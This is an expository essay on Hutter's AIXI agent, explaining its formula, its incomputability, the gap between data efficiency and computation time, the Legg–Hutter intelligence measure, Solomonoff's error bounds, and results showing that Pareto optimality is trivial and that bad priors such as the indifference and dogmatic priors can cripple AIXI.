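# AIXI's optimality and the time it takes to act

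## What AIXI is and the turn-taking world it is defined in

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent. Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist now at Google DeepMind and the Australian National University, developed it in work that began in 2000 and led to a book in 2005. He wanted to define the best possible behaviour for an agent that starts out knowing nothing about its surroundings. The agent considers every environment that a computer program could produce, gives more weight to those produced by shorter programs, rules out those that its experience contradicts, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can do this calculation exactly, so AIXI serves as a theoretical limit. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use it this way in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI.

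The word "optimal" comes up in nearly every description of AIXI, and it is easy to misread. On the discussion forum LessWrong, under a post called *Dreams of AIXI*, a reader asked what it meant for AIXI to be "the optimal time bounded AI", and why, if it was so good, people still bothered with neural networks. The post had invited the question, since it claimed that a slightly modified, time-limited version of AIXI was "still universal and optimal". Another commenter answered that AIXI is no such thing. What it is optimal at, the commenter wrote, is reaching correct conclusions from the smallest amount of data. (Hutter's time-limited variant, AIXItl, is a different agent with a different guarantee.)

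The correction is roughly right, and it matters because an agent can need very little data and still take far too long to act. AIXI's definition specifies both the quantity it maximises and how much computation each action takes.

### The interaction cycle

Hutter sets AIXI in the usual framework of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns from numerical rewards. The agent and its environment take turns. In each interaction cycle, the agent outputs an action and the environment returns a percept, made up of an observation (a camera image, say) and a reward. Aslanides calls this a "turn-based game" in *AIXIjs*, a website with demonstrations of AIXI and its relatives.

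The actions and percepts so far, in order, make up the history. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every possible history, and in the theory an agent is its policy. The horizon is the number of cycles over which the agent adds up its reward. In the simplest version of AIXI, the horizon runs to the end of a fixed lifetime of $m$ cycles. Other versions let the agent live forever and give later rewards less and less weight so that the total stays finite.

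*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) uses chess to show why the horizon matters. Each cycle is one move, and the reward is 1 for winning a game and 0 otherwise. An agent that looks only one cycle ahead sees no difference between its moves until one of them gives checkmate, so it plays terribly. Rewarding it for the number of pieces it has left would hardly help. An agent whose horizon is much longer than a game plays to win.

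### Planning when the environment is known

Suppose first that the agent knows its environment: for every history and every action, it has the correct probability of each possible next percept. It then has nothing to learn and only needs to plan, which it does by working backwards. In the last cycle, the value of an action is just its expected reward, and the agent takes the best one. One cycle earlier, the value of an action is the expected reward now plus the value of continuing as well as possible afterwards, averaged over the percepts that might come. As a formula, with $h$ for the history, $a$ for an action, $e$ for a percept, $r(e)$ for its reward and $\mu$ for the known probabilities:

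$$V_k(h) = \max_{a} \sum_{e} \mu(e \mid h\,a)\,\big[\,r(e) + V_{k+1}(h\,a\,e)\,\big], \qquad V_{m+1} = 0$$

This procedure is called expectimax because it alternates between taking an expectation and taking a maximum. If the actions, the percepts and the horizon are finite and a computer can calculate $\mu$, expectimax will finish, but it can take a lot of computation. With two actions and two possible percepts per cycle, a tree of possibilities twenty cycles deep has $4^{20}$ end points, or about a trillion.

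### Replacing the known environment with all of them

AIXI is not given $\mu$, so Hutter's second step replaces $\mu$ with a weighted average over all computable environments.

A Turing machine is an idealised computer that follows a finite table of rules for reading and writing symbols on an endless tape. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine, given the right program, which is a string of bits with a definite length. An environment is computable if some program can read the agent's actions and write out the percepts (or, where chance is involved, calculate their probabilities). The environment's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that does this. A world in which every reward is 1 has very low complexity, while one whose rewards follow a list of a million coin flips almost certainly has high complexity, because the program has to contain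 the list.

The universal prior, which comes from Ray Solomonoff's work on induction in the 1960s, gives a program of $l$ bits the weight $2^{-l}$, so each extra bit halves the weight. If you feed the universal machine random coin flips, $2^{-l}$ is the chance that the first $l$ flips spell out that program. When several programs produce the same environment, their weights add up. The shortest contributes the most, which is why Aslanides writes the weight of an environment as 2 to the power of minus its Kolmogorov complexity.

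Program lengths depend on the choice of universal machine. But any such machine can imitate any other with an interpreter of fixed size, so switching machines lengthens the shortest programs by at most a fixed amount. Genewein and colleagues mention that theorists often treat the choice as irrelevant in the limit, but that it may still matter in practice.

With that in hand, AIXI fits on one line. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the version with a fixed lifetime $m$, where $o$ stands for observations, $r$ for rewards, $U$ for the universal machine, $q$ for an environment program and $\ell(q)$ for its length:

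$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \big[\, r_k + \cdots + r_m \,\big] \sum_{q \,:\, U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m) \,=\, o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum collects the weights of all programs that, given the agent's actions, would output exactly this sequence of percepts, including past ones. AIXI learns only by excluding programs that would have produced a different past. The square bracket contains the total reward still to come. The alternating maxima and sums on the left are expectimax again. The same formula covers noisy environments, since a noisy environment is a mixture of deterministic ones. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) gives the same definition more compactly, describing AIXI as the optimal policy in the mixture of all the environments.

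### A calculation by hand

Take a world with two levers and a lifetime of two cycles, and pretend that only two environment programs exist.

| Program | Length | Weight | Left lever pays | Right lever pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 bits | 1/4 | 3 | 0 |
| B | 3 bits | 1/8 | 3 | 8 |

Program A has twice the weight of program B, so the agent starts with probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. (The formula uses the raw weights and never divides by their total, which makes no difference to the choice.)

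With a horizon of one cycle, the agent would pull the left lever, because it gives a certain 3 while the other lever gives an expected 8 × 1/3, or about 2.67. With a horizon of two, it has to compare total rewards over both cycles. If it pulls left first, it gets 3 and learns nothing, because both programs predicted a 3. It then faces the one-cycle problem and pulls left again, for a total of 6.

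If the agent pulls right first, it learns from the reward which program is running. With probability 2/3 the reward is 0, which rules out B, and the agent collects 3 from the left lever in the second cycle. With probability 1/3 the reward is 8, which rules out A, and the agent pulls right again for a total of 16. The expected total is 2/3 × 3 + 1/3 × 16, or about 7.33, so AIXI pulls the right lever.

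The agent gives up a better immediate bet to gain information, even though the formula has no explicit term for exploration. It does this because the formula alternates maxima and sums. An agent that had to commit to both pulls in advance could do no better than pulling left twice, for a total of 6. The additional 1.33 comes entirely from choosing the second pull after seeing the first reward.

### What no computer can finish

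Real AIXI sums over infinitely many programs, some of which never produce anything. We can add a third program, C, to the example. It is one bit long and has a weight of 1/2. C has been running for a very long time without producing its first percept, and if it ever does, its levers will give the same rewards as A's.

If C eventually produces output, it holds 4/7 of the total weight and B's share falls to 1/7. The expected totals are then 6 for starting with the left lever and about 4.86 for starting with the right, so AIXI pulls left. If C runs forever without output, it gets no weight and AIXI pulls right, as before. Even running C for another million years may not show which case is true. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop.

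There are degrees of this trouble, and Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, set out the standard terms for them:

- A number is computable if a program can calculate it to any desired precision and then stop.
- It is lower semicomputable if a program can approach it from below without ever knowing how far there is to go. The total weight of the programs that fit a history is like this. Run all programs side by side, and add a program's weight whenever it reproduces the history. The running total only ever rises, but some program like C may always be about to raise it further.
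- It is limit computable if a program's guesses eventually settle on it, perhaps after going up and down many times, and with no signal that they have settled. The probability of the next percept given the history is an example, since it is one rising total divided by another.

Leike and Hutter compare a limit-computing program to an anytime algorithm because one can stop it at any moment and read off a preliminary answer. That answer will be close to the truth if the program has run long enough, but nobody knows how long that is.

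An oracle is an imagined device that answers any question of a certain kind in one step, even though no algorithm can answer every question of that kind. A halting oracle determines whether any given program will ever stop, so it would settle C immediately. AIXI's exact place on this scale depends on details such as what it does when two actions tie.

AIXI has no running time, because no program computes its actions exactly. One participant in the LessWrong thread put its running time at "astronomically larger than the universe". That can be true of expectimax in a known environment, but it understates the difficulty of computing AIXI's actions.

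### A cycle counter but no clock

The amount of computation AIXI needs, whether enormous or infinite, makes no difference to the reward it collects in theory. This follows from how Hutter models the interaction cycle. The agent and environment are two Turing machines that share two tapes. The agent writes its action on one tape. The environment reads the action and writes a percept on the other tape, which the agent then reads. Each machine also has a private work tape that the other can't read, so each can read the other's symbols only once they are on a shared tape.

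So while the agent computes on its work tape, the environment has nothing to read and stands still. The next percept is the same whether the agent computes for a thousand steps or for a number of steps with a thousand digits. Later work keeps this arrangement. *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (2018) spells out the same strict alternation, and in *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) the environment is again a Turing machine with the agent's actions on its input tape.

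In the formula, the subscript $k$ counts cycles, but no symbol represents seconds or steps of computation. A policy doesn't specify them either, because it is only a mapping from histories to actions. A program that responds within a microsecond and one that takes a century are therefore the same agent if they always choose the same actions.

Including a clock reading in every observation would not repair this, because the environment program receives only the agent's actions. Any "time" it writes into the observation can depend only on the actions so far (and on chance, in a noisy environment), so the fast program and the slow one would receive the same readings. Hutter writes that his chess agent tries to win as many games as possible in as short a time as possible, but he measures time in moves.

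The omission is deliberate. Aslanides describes AIXI and its variants as attempts to say what rational behaviour would be "if computation weren't an issue", and Hutter had a good reason to set computation aside. He points out that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial but not driving a car, because it is hard even to state the driving problem precisely. AIXI was meant to provide that precise statement. But driving is an awkward example for a theory that leaves out real time, because traffic keeps moving between the driver's actions. Genewein and colleagues list the fact that the physical world runs in real time among the limits on any superintelligent system.

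## Reward per action and reward per second

One can judge an agent by the reward it collects in a given number of interaction cycles or in a given number of seconds. AIXI's optimality results all use the first measure. If good decisions take a long time to compute, the two measures can rank the same agents in opposite orders.

### Two kinds of optimality

Let $R_n(\pi,\mu)$ be the expected total reward that a policy $\pi$ earns over the first $n$ cycles in an environment $\mu$. One policy is more data-efficient than another, for that environment and that $n$, if its $R_n$ is higher. In a prediction task where a correct guess earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the more data-efficient policy is expected to make fewer errors in $n$ guesses.

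Computation-time optimality concerns seconds. A policy has no speed of its own, so the definition needs a program $p$ that carries out the policy and a machine $M$ that runs the program. If $N(B)$ is the number of cycles that the program completes within $B$ seconds, the quantity to maximise is

$$G_B(p, M, \mu) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r_1 + r_2 + \cdots + r_{N(B)} \,\big]$$

A program is computation-time optimal for a given machine, environment and budget $B$ if no other program achieves a higher $G_B$. When the environment is unknown, one can average $R_m$ or $G_B$ over a prior on environments. AIXI with lifetime $m$ maximises the average of $R_m$ under the universal prior.

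In Hutter's framework, a faster computer leaves $R_n$ unchanged but usually raises $G_B$. A program that never finishes computing its first action has $N(B) = 0$ for every budget $B$, so it collects no reward, however good its policy would have been.

### Cycles, computing steps and the environment's clock

These definitions rely on three measures of time: the number of interaction cycles, the number of steps the agent's computer has carried out, and the environment's clock. Whether one can replace another depends on the environment.

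In chess without a clock, the position changes only when somebody moves, so a player could spend a month on a move without the board changing. The environment's clock is then the same as the cycle counter, and the number of computing steps taken before a move doesn't affect the environment.

With a chess clock, however, computing steps spent on one move leave less time for later moves, even though the position doesn't change while the player is thinking. If each player has 90 minutes for the whole game, a player who spends ten minutes on each of the first nine moves has no time left for the tenth.

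On a road, the environment keeps changing while the agent computes. A car at 108 km/h travels 60 metres during two seconds of computation, and the action that was best for the old position may be useless in the new one. Cycles can't be converted into seconds at a fixed rate here, because the length of a cycle depends on the program.

If every agent acts at the same fixed rate, reward per action and reward per second rank agents the same way. At ten actions per second, for example, 600 cycles always take a minute. But every agent must then compute each action within a tenth of a second, and nothing in AIXI's definition ensures that.

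Hutter and Shane Legg say in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) that turn-taking "is not a serious restriction" on their framework. They are right about the notation. You can divide a drive into cycles of a tenth of a second and include "keep the wheel as it is" among the actions. Hutter shows that the framework can also represent simultaneous moves, provided that each percept doesn't depend on the agent's latest action. These methods specify the order of events, but the framework still assumes that thinking takes no time.

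### An invented example

Suppose an agent faces the same kind of decision again and again. (The numbers are made up.) If it thinks for $T$ seconds, its decision earns a reward of $1 - e^{-T}$, so more thought always helps, but less and less. Carrying out the decision takes one second. The reward per second is therefore

$$f(T) = \frac{1 - e^{-T}}{T + 1}$$

| Thinking time $T$ (seconds) | Reward per action | Reward per second |
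|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.087 |
| 0.5 | 0.393 | 0.262 |
| 1.15 | 0.683 | 0.318 |
| 3 | 0.950 | 0.238 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.091 |
| 100 | almost exactly 1 | 0.0099 |

As the thinking time $T$ grows, reward per action rises towards 1, while reward per second peaks and then falls towards zero. Setting the derivative of $f$ to zero gives $e^{T} = T + 2$, so the peak is at $T \approx 1.15$. At that point, further thought adds reward at a rate of $e^{-T}$, or about 0.318 per second, which equals the agent's average reward per second. Beyond it, further thought adds less than this average, so the agent would do better to act and move on to the next decision.

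Agent A thinks for 1.15 seconds before each action, and agent B thinks for 10. Over 100 actions, B collects more reward, almost 100 compared with about 68 for A. Over an hour, A takes about 1,674 actions and collects about 1,144, while B takes 327 actions and collects about 327, so A earns about 3.5 times as much reward per second.

The ranking by reward per second also depends on the hardware. If both agents run the same programs on a computer that is 100 times faster, their rewards per action stay the same, but they spend less time thinking. Carrying out a decision still takes a second. B now thinks for 0.1 seconds and earns 0.91 per second, while A thinks for about a hundredth of a second and earns 0.68. B overtakes A once the computer is about 18 times faster than the original.

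AIXI can't be treated as the far end of the table, with the best possible decisions and an enormous $T$, because its exact calculation never finishes. Every agent in the table finishes thinking eventually, so a fast enough computer could make any of them act in time, but no speed-up could do this for AIXI.

Learning, which the example leaves out, complicates the comparison further. In an hour, A receives about five times as many percepts as B. If the agents had to learn their task from those percepts, A could learn less from each one than B does and still learn more in the hour. Data efficiency therefore matters most when percepts are scarce or hard to obtain, and less when an agent can get more of them by acting quickly.

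### Very little to learn, a vast amount to compute

Hutter's example from cryptography is a harder case than any smooth curve. In RSA encryption, anyone can encrypt a message with a public key, but decrypting it requires the two prime numbers whose product is part of that key. In a toy version, the primes are 11 and 13, their product is 143, and encrypting a message means raising it to the 7th power and keeping the remainder after dividing by 143. The message 9 becomes 48. Someone who knows the primes can work out that raising 48 to the 103rd power and again keeping the remainder recovers the 9.

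An environment could show the agent a public key and an encrypted message in each cycle, and give a reward of 1 for the original message. The agent would have hardly anything to learn. A short program can find the two primes and use them to decrypt the message, and the percept already determines the answer because only one message could have produced the encrypted one. AIXI would need very few cycles to learn the task, and in this sense, Hutter writes, decryption is easy for it.

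But the program is extremely slow. Trial division can factor 143 by trying 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11, but real keys can have more than 600 digits and could require around $10^{308}$ divisions. Faster methods exist, but Hutter accepts that finding the factors would still take an impractical amount of time. He answers that in AIXI "we are not talking about computation time", only about learning in the fewest cycles. He counts separating data efficiency from computation-time efficiency among the key insights that allowed an elegant theory.

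A combination lock is hard to open for lack of information rather than computation. With four digits there are 10,000 possible codes, and each wrong try rules out only one. If all the codes are equally likely, AIXI needs about 5,000 tries on average, the same as a person who keeps a list of the codes already tried. Unlimited computation doesn't reduce that number because AIXI can learn the code only by trying the lock.

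A pseudonymous computer scientist makes the same distinction in a forum post, *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, using the term "maximum inference" for everything that follows from some data, whether or not anyone can work it out in time. If all you know is that the first of three siblings is male and the second female, no amount of intelligence will tell you the sex of the third. A map and a list of cities, however, are enough to determine the shortest round trip, since you could try every route. The post claims that finding it for a couple of hundred cities would take longer than the lifespan of the universe. That is true of trying every route, but specialised software has found provably shortest tours through tens of thousands of cities, so a problem that looks hopeless by brute force can still have a much faster solution.

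Cryptographers designed RSA to make the gap between what the data determine and what anyone can compute as wide as possible. Ordinary tasks such as handling traffic weren't designed that way, so RSA may tell us little about them. The post grants that the existence of such problems doesn't prove a limit on practical learning. But RSA does establish that no general bound connects the data a task needs to the computation it needs. A task can need only a few cycles of data and still need more computation than anyone will ever have.

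The timing of the computing also matters. If the public key stays the same, an agent that somehow factored it before the first message arrived could decrypt every later message immediately. The forum post describes intelligence largely as a store of patterns worked out in advance, such as the multiplication table a child memorises to avoid repeated addition. Time per action covers only the computing between a percept and the next action, so an agent with a short time per action may have done an enormous amount of work beforehand.

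### The Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence

If reward per second and reward per action can disagree this badly, which of them should count as intelligence? Legg and Hutter chose reward per action. They begin with an informal definition, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turn it into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

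Here $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ in environment $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment. $E$ contains all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. The score is a weighted sum of the agent's expected total reward in each environment in $E$, with more weight on simpler environments.

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because it plays one complex game superbly and fails at everything else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a simple agent that keeps a table of which action has led to reward after which observation. AIXI gets the highest possible score because the measure derives from an ordering of agents that Hutter had built from AIXI's equations.

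The measure rewards quick learning, with speed counted in cycles. In one of Legg and Hutter's test environments, the agent earns $2^{-k}$ in cycle $k$ if its action differs from its previous one, and nothing otherwise. An agent that alternates reliably from cycle 3 onwards collects a total of 0.25 from then on, while one that starts in cycle 10 collects about 0.002. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that the measure tests how quickly an agent learns from data and ignores the computing resources it uses, and they suggest calling a fast learner "data efficient".

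Legg and Hutter knew of definitions that included limits on time or resources. The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had required appropriate behaviour "within some limits of speed and complexity", and the inventor Ray Kurzweil had defined intelligence as the optimal use of limited resources, including time. Legg and Hutter call such additions "either superfluous, or wrong". They argue that if limited computing power is an unavoidable part of reality, every real agent is subject to it and the definition need not mention it. If it is avoidable, the addition gives absurd results. Somebody might discover a vastly more powerful kind of computer, and it would be odd to deny that machines built with it were intelligent.

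They also imagine a rat that can learn and solve problems as well as a human. Its smaller brain would not lead anyone to call it more intelligent than a human.

Legg and Hutter raise the same objection to a test by W. D. Smith, which allowed only problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. They argue that if a breakthrough let agents solve some harder problems as well, those agents would surely be more intelligent. They still regard efficiency, getting the most intelligence per unit of computation, as a central goal of AI research, but they don't want it in the definition of intelligence.

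### Three attempts to bring time in

The universal intelligence measure can't be used directly as a test, though a definition doesn't have to be. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg, 2011) addresses the problem that the score is only asymptotically computable, so nobody can directly calculate an agent's exact value. A real test has to stop at some point, so time matters whether or not the definition mentions it.

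In *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011) propose testing general intelligence with a large collection of games. They object that $\Upsilon$ is the same for two agents that behave identically, even if one needs infinitely more computation and would never act in practice. They suggest that the tester either give the agent unlimited time and reduce its score according to the resources it uses, or give every agent the same limited time and score what it achieves.

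They give a simple example of a penalty, a measure the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed in 2010 that weights an agent's performance by the resources it consumes. They consider it seriously flawed because a "hyperactive" agent can exploit it by acting at random and extremely fast. The agent's reward per action is low, but its score is huge because that reward is divided by almost no computation.

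Dividing reward by seconds of thought alone can favour an agent that barely thinks. In the invented example, suppose a random guess earns 0.05 and thought raises the reward from there towards 1 at the same pace as before. The agent that thinks for 1.15 seconds then scores about 0.61, while one that thinks for a thousandth of a second scores about 51. Reward per second did not have this problem in the table because every action also took a second to carry out, even a hurried guess. A penalty that counts only computation leaves out that time.

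The flaw doesn't rule out every penalty for computation. If random behaviour earned zero reward on average, dividing by a short computing time wouldn't raise its score. One could also subtract a penalty for computation instead of dividing by it, but then someone has to decide how much reward a second of computing is worth, and the ranking depends on that choice. The objection would also apply to using Legg and Hutter's "intelligence per unit of computation" as a score, which they don't propose.

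Schaul and colleagues prefer the fixed budget. Their agent divides its time into a learning phase, in which rewards don't count, and an evaluation phase, in which they do. The agent decides when to switch and can't switch back. The environment restarts at the switch, because otherwise an agent could switch just before a success it expected. The score is the average reward over the episodes (games, for example) that the agent completes during evaluation, or zero if it never switches.

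The test averages rewards instead of summing them, again to deal with hyperactive agents, but this has a drawback. Suppose each decision in the invented example is an episode, the learning phase is left out, and the time limit is 60 seconds. An agent that thinks for 50 seconds completes one episode and scores almost 1, while Agent A completes 27 and scores 0.68. When the environment waits for the agent, the test therefore measures average reward per episode within the time limit, and an agent gains nothing by finishing early.

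This is a good reason for another of their recommendations, which is to let the environment keep running while the agent thinks and to record a "pass" as its action until it decides. How much reward a slow agent loses then depends on the game. It may lose none in a puzzle and all of it in a car race.

Another proposal is an "anytime" test, which an examiner can stop at any moment and still get an estimate of the agent's intelligence. José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe worked towards such a test in *Measuring universal intelligence* (2010). Insa Cabrera built a system for running tests of this kind in *Una arquitectura para la evaluación de sistemas inteligentes* (2010), a student project in Valencia supervised by Hernández-Orallo. According to the project report, the test should suit humans, animals and machines, adapt to the speed of whoever is taking it, and give a rough result quickly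 or a reliable one with more time.

A test that adapts to an agent's speed by giving slow agents more time does not reward speed, because slowness no longer affects the result. *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) considers fixing the same amount of physical time for every environment instead. A fast agent can then move about at random at first to gather observations, and use what it has learned for the rest of the test. Acting quickly at random is a sensible way to learn here, although it was a way to cheat in Goertzel's kind of measure. The examiner can't divide the time among too many environments, though, because many agents would never find the pattern in only a few interactions.

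### Does speed belong in the definition?

The rat example is the weakest part of the case against including speed. It shows that brain size doesn't matter, but intuitions about time are different. Few people would call two people equally intelligent if one solved a set of problems in an hour and the other needed ten years.

The claim that resource limits are superfluous is more serious, and it is partly right. A real agent with too little computing power will choose worse actions, which will lower its $\Upsilon$. But $\Upsilon$ doesn't measure how long the agent takes to choose them. A program that needs a century per action can rank above one that needs a second, as long as its actions are slightly better. In principle, one could keep the definition and put the time pressure into the environments, and Schaul and colleagues point out that rewards can reflect the value of finishing quickly.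 However, Legg and Hutter's environments, like AIXI's, receive only the agent's actions, so their rewards can't depend on how long the agent thinks.

The best reason to leave time out is that once speed counts, the score depends on the machine as well as the program, so a hardware upgrade can reverse a ranking of unchanged programs. Schaul and colleagues try to limit this by counting processor instructions instead of seconds. This works if the environment waits for the program to act, but not on a road, where a car going 30 metres per second covers that distance however many instructions the computer executes in that second.

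The Legg–Hutter measure is the right one for comparing ways of learning and choosing, since timing the agents would only mix in the effects of hardware. But hardware matters when comparing machines that have to act in a world that changes while they compute. For that comparison, a fixed budget of real time in an environment that keeps running is better than a penalty for computation, because nobody has to decide how large the penalty should be. Bounded optimality, an older idea, likewise depends on how well a program does on a particular machine. Schaul and colleagues admit only computable agents to their test, which rules out AIXI. If AIXI took part anyway, without an oracle, it would still be working on its first decision when the time ran out, and would score zero.

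## How well AIXI learns from data

This section counts only interaction cycles and ignores computation time. AIXI learns by predicting percepts, and a strong theorem limits how many errors its prediction method can make. But the theorem applies only to a predictor that observes without acting. When actions change what happens next, no agent can have a comparable guarantee, and it is much harder to say in what sense AIXI is optimal.

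### Solomonoff's bound on prediction errors

Solomonoff's predictor reads a sequence of bits one at a time. Before each bit, it uses the universal prior to give a probability for a 0 and for a 1. Let $\xi(x)$ be the total weight of all programs whose output begins with the string $x$. After the bits $x_{<t}$, the predictor gives the next bit $x_t$ the probability $\xi(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \xi(x_{1:t})/\xi(x_{<t})$. This is the fraction, by weight, of the programs consistent with the bits so far that output $x_t$ next.

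If the sequence involves no chance, a perfect predictor would give every bit a probability of 1. The squared error at step $t$ is then $(1-\xi(x_t \mid x_{<t}))^2$, and Hutter limits its sum over all time in one line:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\big(1-\xi(x_t \mid x_{<t})\big)^2 \;\le\; -\tfrac12\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\ln \xi(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \;=\; -\tfrac12\ln \xi(x_{1:\infty}) \;\le\; \tfrac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(x_{1:\infty})$$

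The first inequality holds because $(1-a)^2$ is at most $-\tfrac12\ln a$ when $a$ lies between 0 and 1. The equality holds because multiplying the probabilities of each bit given the bits before it gives the probability of the whole sequence. The last inequality holds because $\xi$ includes the shortest program for the sequence, whose weight is $2^{-K}$.

With noise, the right comparison is the true probability $\mu$, and the bound becomes

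$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\big(\xi(0 \mid x_{<t})-\mu(0 \mid x_{<t})\big)^2\Big] \;\le\; \tfrac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu) + c$$

Up to a constant factor, $\xi$ assigns every string at least $2^{-K(\mu)}$ times its true probability. The natural logarithm of the true probability divided by $\xi$'s is therefore at most $K(\mu)\ln 2$ plus a constant. The expected value of this logarithm is a sum with one term per step, and each term is at least twice the expected squared error at that step.

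For an environment of 100 bits, leaving out the constant $c$, the bound on the expected total squared error is about 35, however long the sequence runs. Each step where the predicted probability is off by 0.1 or more adds at least 0.01 to that total, so there can be at most about 3,500 such steps on average.

Without noise, there is a simpler way to see why the errors run out. Suppose the predictor always guesses the more probable bit. Whenever it guesses wrong, the programs that predicted the wrong bit drop out, and they held at least half of the surviving weight. After 101 wrong guesses, at most $2^{-101}$ would be left. But the true program has a weight of $2^{-100}$ and never drops out, so the predictor can make at most 100 mistakes.

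The bound limits how many errors the predictor makes, but not when it makes them. For example, a short program can write a billion zeros and then only ones, and the predictor will give the first 1 a very low probability. The bound is also useless unless the program is much shorter than the data. For a list of a million coin flips, it allows a total squared error of about 347,000, but always predicting 50% would give a total of 250,000.

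The constant $c$ depends on the universal machine. If the new machine needs a 1,000-bit interpreter to simulate the old one, switching raises the bound by at most about 347. This increase is large for a small problem, but it doesn't grow with the length of the sequence.

### The cost of not knowing the environment

People usually make predictions in order to decide something. Suppose that each decision leads to a loss between 0 and 1. Let $L_n^{\mu}$ be the expected total loss over $n$ decisions for someone who knows the true probabilities, and $L_n^{\xi}$ the same for someone who relies on the universal prior. Hutter gives this bound on the difference:

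$$0 \;\le\; L_n^{\xi}-L_n^{\mu} \;\le\; 2\ln 2\; K(\mu) + 2\sqrt{L_n^{\mu}\,\ln 2\; K(\mu)}$$

In a 100-bit environment where noise flips one bit in ten at random, a predictor that knows the rule expects 10,000 errors in 100,000 guesses, and the universal predictor expects at most about 1,800 more. In ten million guesses, the predictor that knows the rule expects a million errors, and the universal predictor expects at most about 16,800 more. The limit on extra errors per guess therefore falls from about 1.8% to 0.17%.

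A related inequality shows that no other predictor can have a much lower expected loss than the universal one if the environment is simple. The bounds support Hutter's conclusion that, "ignoring computational issues", sequence prediction has a universal solution.

### An irreversible first choice

All of this depends on the predictor seeing the correct answer after every guess, and on its guesses not affecting the bits that follow. An agent, however, sees only what follows the action it took.

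Hutter shows that AIXI's universal probabilities of percepts, given the actions taken, converge to the true ones. But Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that this result covers only the actions AIXI takes. AIXI learns to predict the value of its own policy, but generally not the value of other actions.

Hutter gives an example in which good predictions don't help. There are two environments and two actions, 0 and 1. In one environment, starting with action 0 leads to "heaven", a reward of 1 in every cycle, and starting with action 1 leads to "hell", a reward of 0 in every cycle. In the other environment, the outcomes are swapped. After the first cycle, the agent's actions have no effect on its reward.

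An agent that knows which of the two environments it is in collects a total reward of $m$ over a lifetime of $m$ cycles. An agent that doesn't know, and always takes the same first action, collects $m$ in one environment and nothing in the other. If it chooses its first action by tossing a coin, its expected reward is $m/2$ in both.

Both environments have very short programs. If we count each missing reward as a loss, the informed agent loses nothing, so a bound like the one for prediction would limit the ignorant agent's loss to a constant. But its actual loss can be $m$, which grows with its lifetime. The agent knows which environment it is in after a single reward, but by then it can no longer avoid the loss.

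Hutter accepts that no useful bound can depend on $K(\mu)$ alone. He argues that we can't blame AIXI for failing at tasks that no policy can solve, so he looks for relative guarantees instead. A policy is self-optimising for a class of environments if its average reward per cycle approaches the best possible in each of them. Hutter proved that if any policy is self-optimising for a class, the Bayesian agent for that class is too. The result applies to bandits (problems like the two levers, with random payouts), repeated games, and many environments in which the agent can always get back to where it was.

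The theorem doesn't apply to AIXI itself. The class of all computable environments includes both of the environments above, so no policy is self-optimising for that class. Hutter's larger claim was that AIXI is "universally optimal", meaning that no program learns in significantly fewer interaction cycles. He presented this as an expectation and hadn't proved it.

### Why Pareto optimality is empty

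Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But Leike and Hutter later showed that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, so this property doesn't distinguish AIXI from other policies.

Their proof applies to any policy, such as one that always pulls the left lever. It assumes that a rival does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. The two policies must then act differently after some history that both can reach. An environment can be built that reproduces the percepts of that history, then makes every later reward 1 if the next action is the original policy's and 0 otherwise. The rival does worse in this environment, which contradicts the assumption.

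This environment is always computable, even if the policy isn't, because its program only has to store one finite history and one action. It works like the heaven and hell example, except that the choice comes in a later cycle. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which Hutter supervised, extends the result to policies that act at random. So AIXI and an agent that chooses its actions by tossing coins are both Pareto optimal.

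### How much depends on the universal machine

AIXI is also Bayes-optimal by definition, meaning that no policy has a higher expected reward under AIXI's prior. Hutter compares this to bandit problems, where people widely accept the Bayesian solution as optimal once they agree on a prior. However, AIXI's prior depends on the choice of universal machine. In prediction, changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of errors, but Leike and Hutter found that it can make AIXI lose almost all the reward it could have earned.

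Their "indifference prior" applies to an agent with two actions and a fixed lifetime of $m$ cycles. The machine reads the first $m$ bits of every program as a mask and swaps the agent's two actions in each cycle where the mask has a 1. If one action achieves a result under one mask, the other action achieves it under another mask. Because all masks have the same weight, both actions always look equally good to AIXI, and its behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

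A "dogmatic prior" can be built around any computable policy, called the dogma. The prior mixes an ordinary universal mixture of environments with an altered copy, which gets nearly all the weight. In the copy, the agent's first departure from the dogma leads to hell, where reward is zero forever. As long as the agent follows the dogma, the original and the copy predict exactly the same percepts, so no experience can shift weight from one to the other.

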